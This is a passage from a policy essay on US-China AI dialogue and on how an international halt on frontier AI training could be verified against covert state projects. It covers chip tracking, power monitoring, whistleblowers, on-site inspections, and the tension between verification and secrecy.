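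At the summit, the two governments nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue between officials on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's new name for it.

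The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if runaway AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems. Neither government has an obvious way to assure the other that such a breach was an accident. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the channel can work, each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on (*VOA's US, China plan AI incident channel*).

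In November Trump and Xi Jinping met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, but he described the agreement in two different ways. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports him saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. An army could satisfy the second version by having a general approve an offensive and leaving every later choice of target to software.

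No written statement from the summit contains the pledge. China's account says that AI should stay under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The pledge is broader but vaguer than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that people must decide on any use of nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult because an outsider cannot see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

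The US and Chinese governments set their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Nothing they have agreed so far limits training or research. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the present relationship allows.

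### Who could run a large covert project

Suppose a halt came into force anyway, and someone wanted to secretly train a forbidden model on 100,000 H100s. The chips would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, and the project could not sell anything without revealing itself. The chips, servers and cooling would use about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. The project would also need specialists, and Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable models.

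A company with auditors, shareholders and lenders would find a covert AI project very hard to hide from its own government. A state's armed forces and intelligence agencies already have secret budgets, closed sites and staff with security clearances, so a government would probably place a covert project with them or under their protection, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat. A government could also let a private company cheat on its behalf, but it would expect something in return. The illegal laboratories that Nora Belrose predicted would probably be much smaller than these projects.

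The military share of the surviving work could therefore be very high. Whether the amount of military work would also rise depends on how much work survives. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

Suppose that 2% of frontier research was military before the halt. If 10% of all the research continues and more than a fifth of that is military, the amount of military research rises. If 60% of it is military, the amount triples, from 2% to 6% of the original total. But if only 1% of the research continues, the amount falls by at least half, even if all the remaining research is military. A halt could therefore increase military frontier research or greatly reduce it, depending largely on how well governments can find the projects that continue.

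### Ways to find hidden work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and that nobody has a large data centre the inspectors don't know about. They describe six largely independent methods for doing this. Three rely on equipment: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

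*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes locating computing power by tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could record them at the source. They could then visit data centres to count the chips and install cameras. None of this requires new technology. Alternatively, servers around the world could send signals to a chip and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server.

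Inspectors can track only the chips they have recorded, however, and many were sold before anyone kept records. Smugglers may have taken hundreds of thousands of chips to China alone. The timing method also depends on a secret digital key inside each chip, and Scher and Thiergart think chips will probably need better protection before anyone can rely on the method.

Large data centres need a lot of electricity and cooling, which intelligence agencies can look for in satellite images and power data. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six methods. An image may show a data centre, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or running a lawful chatbot. Power meters inside a known data centre are more useful, because inspectors can compare the readings with the work the owner has declared. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone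 can identify the kind of work when a government is trying to deceive inspectors.

Inspectors on site can read files and examine computers, which satellites cannot do. Scher suggests that an international judge could approve searches. He also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country. The other country may not refuse, but no member has ever used this right. Inspectors would also need information from another source that gave them reason to suspect a particular site.

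That source could be an employee. Scher proposes secure channels for whistleblowers, large rewards, and asylum for them and their families. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials. Baker and colleagues think both methods need relatively little preparation, but that their effectiveness is uncertain. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. Lie detectors are of little help because research has not shown that they are reliable for screening staff. The Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, but no senior employee defected until 1989.

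Intelligence agencies can search for covert AI projects without a country's permission, but other governments may be unable to check what the agencies report. The mistaken American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 are a good reason to want that ability.

Most of the methods that are ready now therefore depend on people. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the equipment-based methods until engineers make substantial progress on them.

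### Cheaper and distributed training

Scher reports an analysis of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. That is below even the MIRI draft's limit of 16, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a hidden team could come up with ideas with few chips but would need many more to learn which were worth using.

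In distributed training, chips at several sites work together on one model. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They expect a ban would encourage distributed training, because developers would otherwise normally prefer a few large sites.

Progress in methods also lowers the number of chips a project needs. If a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year (an invented rate), it will take 6,250 in four years. MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to slow this decline. Without the ban, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects, and more groups with no state backing could afford to start one. There would then be more hidden work, but a smaller fraction of it might be military.

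Automation may weaken detection methods that rely on people. If AI systems do most of the research, a secret project needs fewer employees, so fewer people can report it. But inspectors could monitor these AI systems much more closely than human researchers, since few people would object on privacy grounds.

### Combining the methods

Several unreliable detection methods can be fairly effective together. Suppose four methods each have a 20% chance of detecting a covert project in a year, and their successes are independent. The chance that all four miss it in one year is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the chance that at least one detects it is 59%. Over two years, the chance that they all miss it falls to 0.8⁸, or 17%, so the chance of detection rises to 83%.

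If the methods are not independent, these figures are too high. A second method helps only when it finds a project that the first one missed. In the extreme case, all four find the same projects, and together they are no better than one.

Dependence over time can reduce the chance of detection even more. Suppose half of all hidden projects are too secure for any method to find, and each method has a 40% chance a year of finding any given one of the others. Each method still has a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen project in the first year, but the combined chance of detection never exceeds 50%, however long inspectors look.

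| | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent methods | 59% | 83% | 99% |
| Four methods that succeed or fail together each year | 20% | 36% | 67% |
| Half of projects undetectable, 40% per method for the rest | 44% | 49% | 50% |

The real methods probably fall somewhere between these cases. Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on the loyalty of the same staff. Inspectors who go only where an intelligence agency sends them will miss whatever the agency missed. A state that is good at keeping secrets is likely to defeat several methods at once, and is also the kind most likely to attempt a large project. Chip records and whistleblowers have less in common, so combining them should work better than combining two methods that rely on the same people.

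Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of the four had a 1% chance a year of wrongly flagging a lawful data centre, about 39 out of every 1,000 lawful data centres would be flagged each year. Governments would have to investigate these cases without treating each one as proof of cheating. A false alarm that nobody could resolve might frighten a rival into starting the kind of project the agreement was meant to prevent.

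### When openness is dangerous

In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections often prevent states from agreeing to limit their weapons, even though a treaty would save all of them money. Each state needs to see enough of the other's forces to be sure that it is not cheating, but a state that reveals that much may also show its enemy what to attack and where it is weak. An agreement is possible only if each side can safely reveal enough to satisfy the other. Often they cannot, so both keep arming even though they would prefer a treaty that both kept.

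Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq shows that the fear can be justified. Press reports in 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used the UN inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. The spying gave his government a reason besides hiding weapons to keep inspectors out.

An inspector who checked the work in an AI data centre might see military plans, intelligence files or the weights of a valuable model. Even a register of large data centres would help an attacker choose targets, which matters if states are prepared to sabotage one another's AI projects, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume.

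Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in "Dual Use Deception" (2023) why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. They attribute the difference to how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civil ones, and how deeply it is built into both the armed forces and the civil economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors must examine them closely to find a violation. If the technology is also deeply built into both sectors, close inspection exposes many other secrets. Agreements are least likely when both conditions hold.

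AI seems to be such a technology. Hospitals, banks and armies use the same chips and often the same models. An agreement that allowed civil AI but banned military AI would therefore be extremely hard to check, and so would the pledge that Bessent described in November.

MIRI's draft avoids part of the difficulty because it limits training runs regardless of their purpose, unlike the ban in the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was for civil or military use, but countries would also give up the civil benefits of more capable models. Inspectors would still have to visit data centres that armies use, so Coe and Vaynman's argument still applies.

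### Checking without seeing everything

Verification researchers reply that inspectors may not need to see the secrets. In one method, the owner of a data centre records what its chips do. Inspectors pick a few pieces of work at random, and separate computers that both sides trust rerun them. If the results match the records, and the declared work accounts for nearly all the time the chips were running, little chip time is left for a hidden training run. The trusted computers report only whether the results match, so the inspectors don't need to see the model or the data.

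Another method limits how much data can enter and leave a group of chips. Training a model across many groups requires them to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering users' questions takes very little. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but very slow ones to the outside. They think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need to visit and monitor the chips, but they wouldn't need to read any code.

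A third proposal would put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor would save samples of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, and its casing would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

These ideas answer Coe and Vaynman in principle, because they let a state prove that it is complying while revealing much less. But each side would have to trust the equipment. A government that suspects its rival of building spyware into a sealed processor will not want the device in its military data centres. Scher and Thiergart call trusted computers for rerunning work "a tall order". Baker and colleagues note that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these technologies. They also warn that governments could abuse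 a verification system to gather power or sensitive information, and suggest requiring the consent of several parties before anyone acts on its findings.

Scher and Thiergart say that greater access can often substitute for the equipment until it exists. Inspectors could visit more buildings and look at more of what they found there. But Coe and Vaynman expect rival states to refuse greater access.

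Privacy-preserving equipment also works only in data centres that inspectors know about. To rule out a hidden one, they might have to search a military base. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host country to cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before such a visit. Inspectors can still check for chemical weapons by taking samples and examining tanks and pipes, but to check for a secret AI project they would need to examine the computers.
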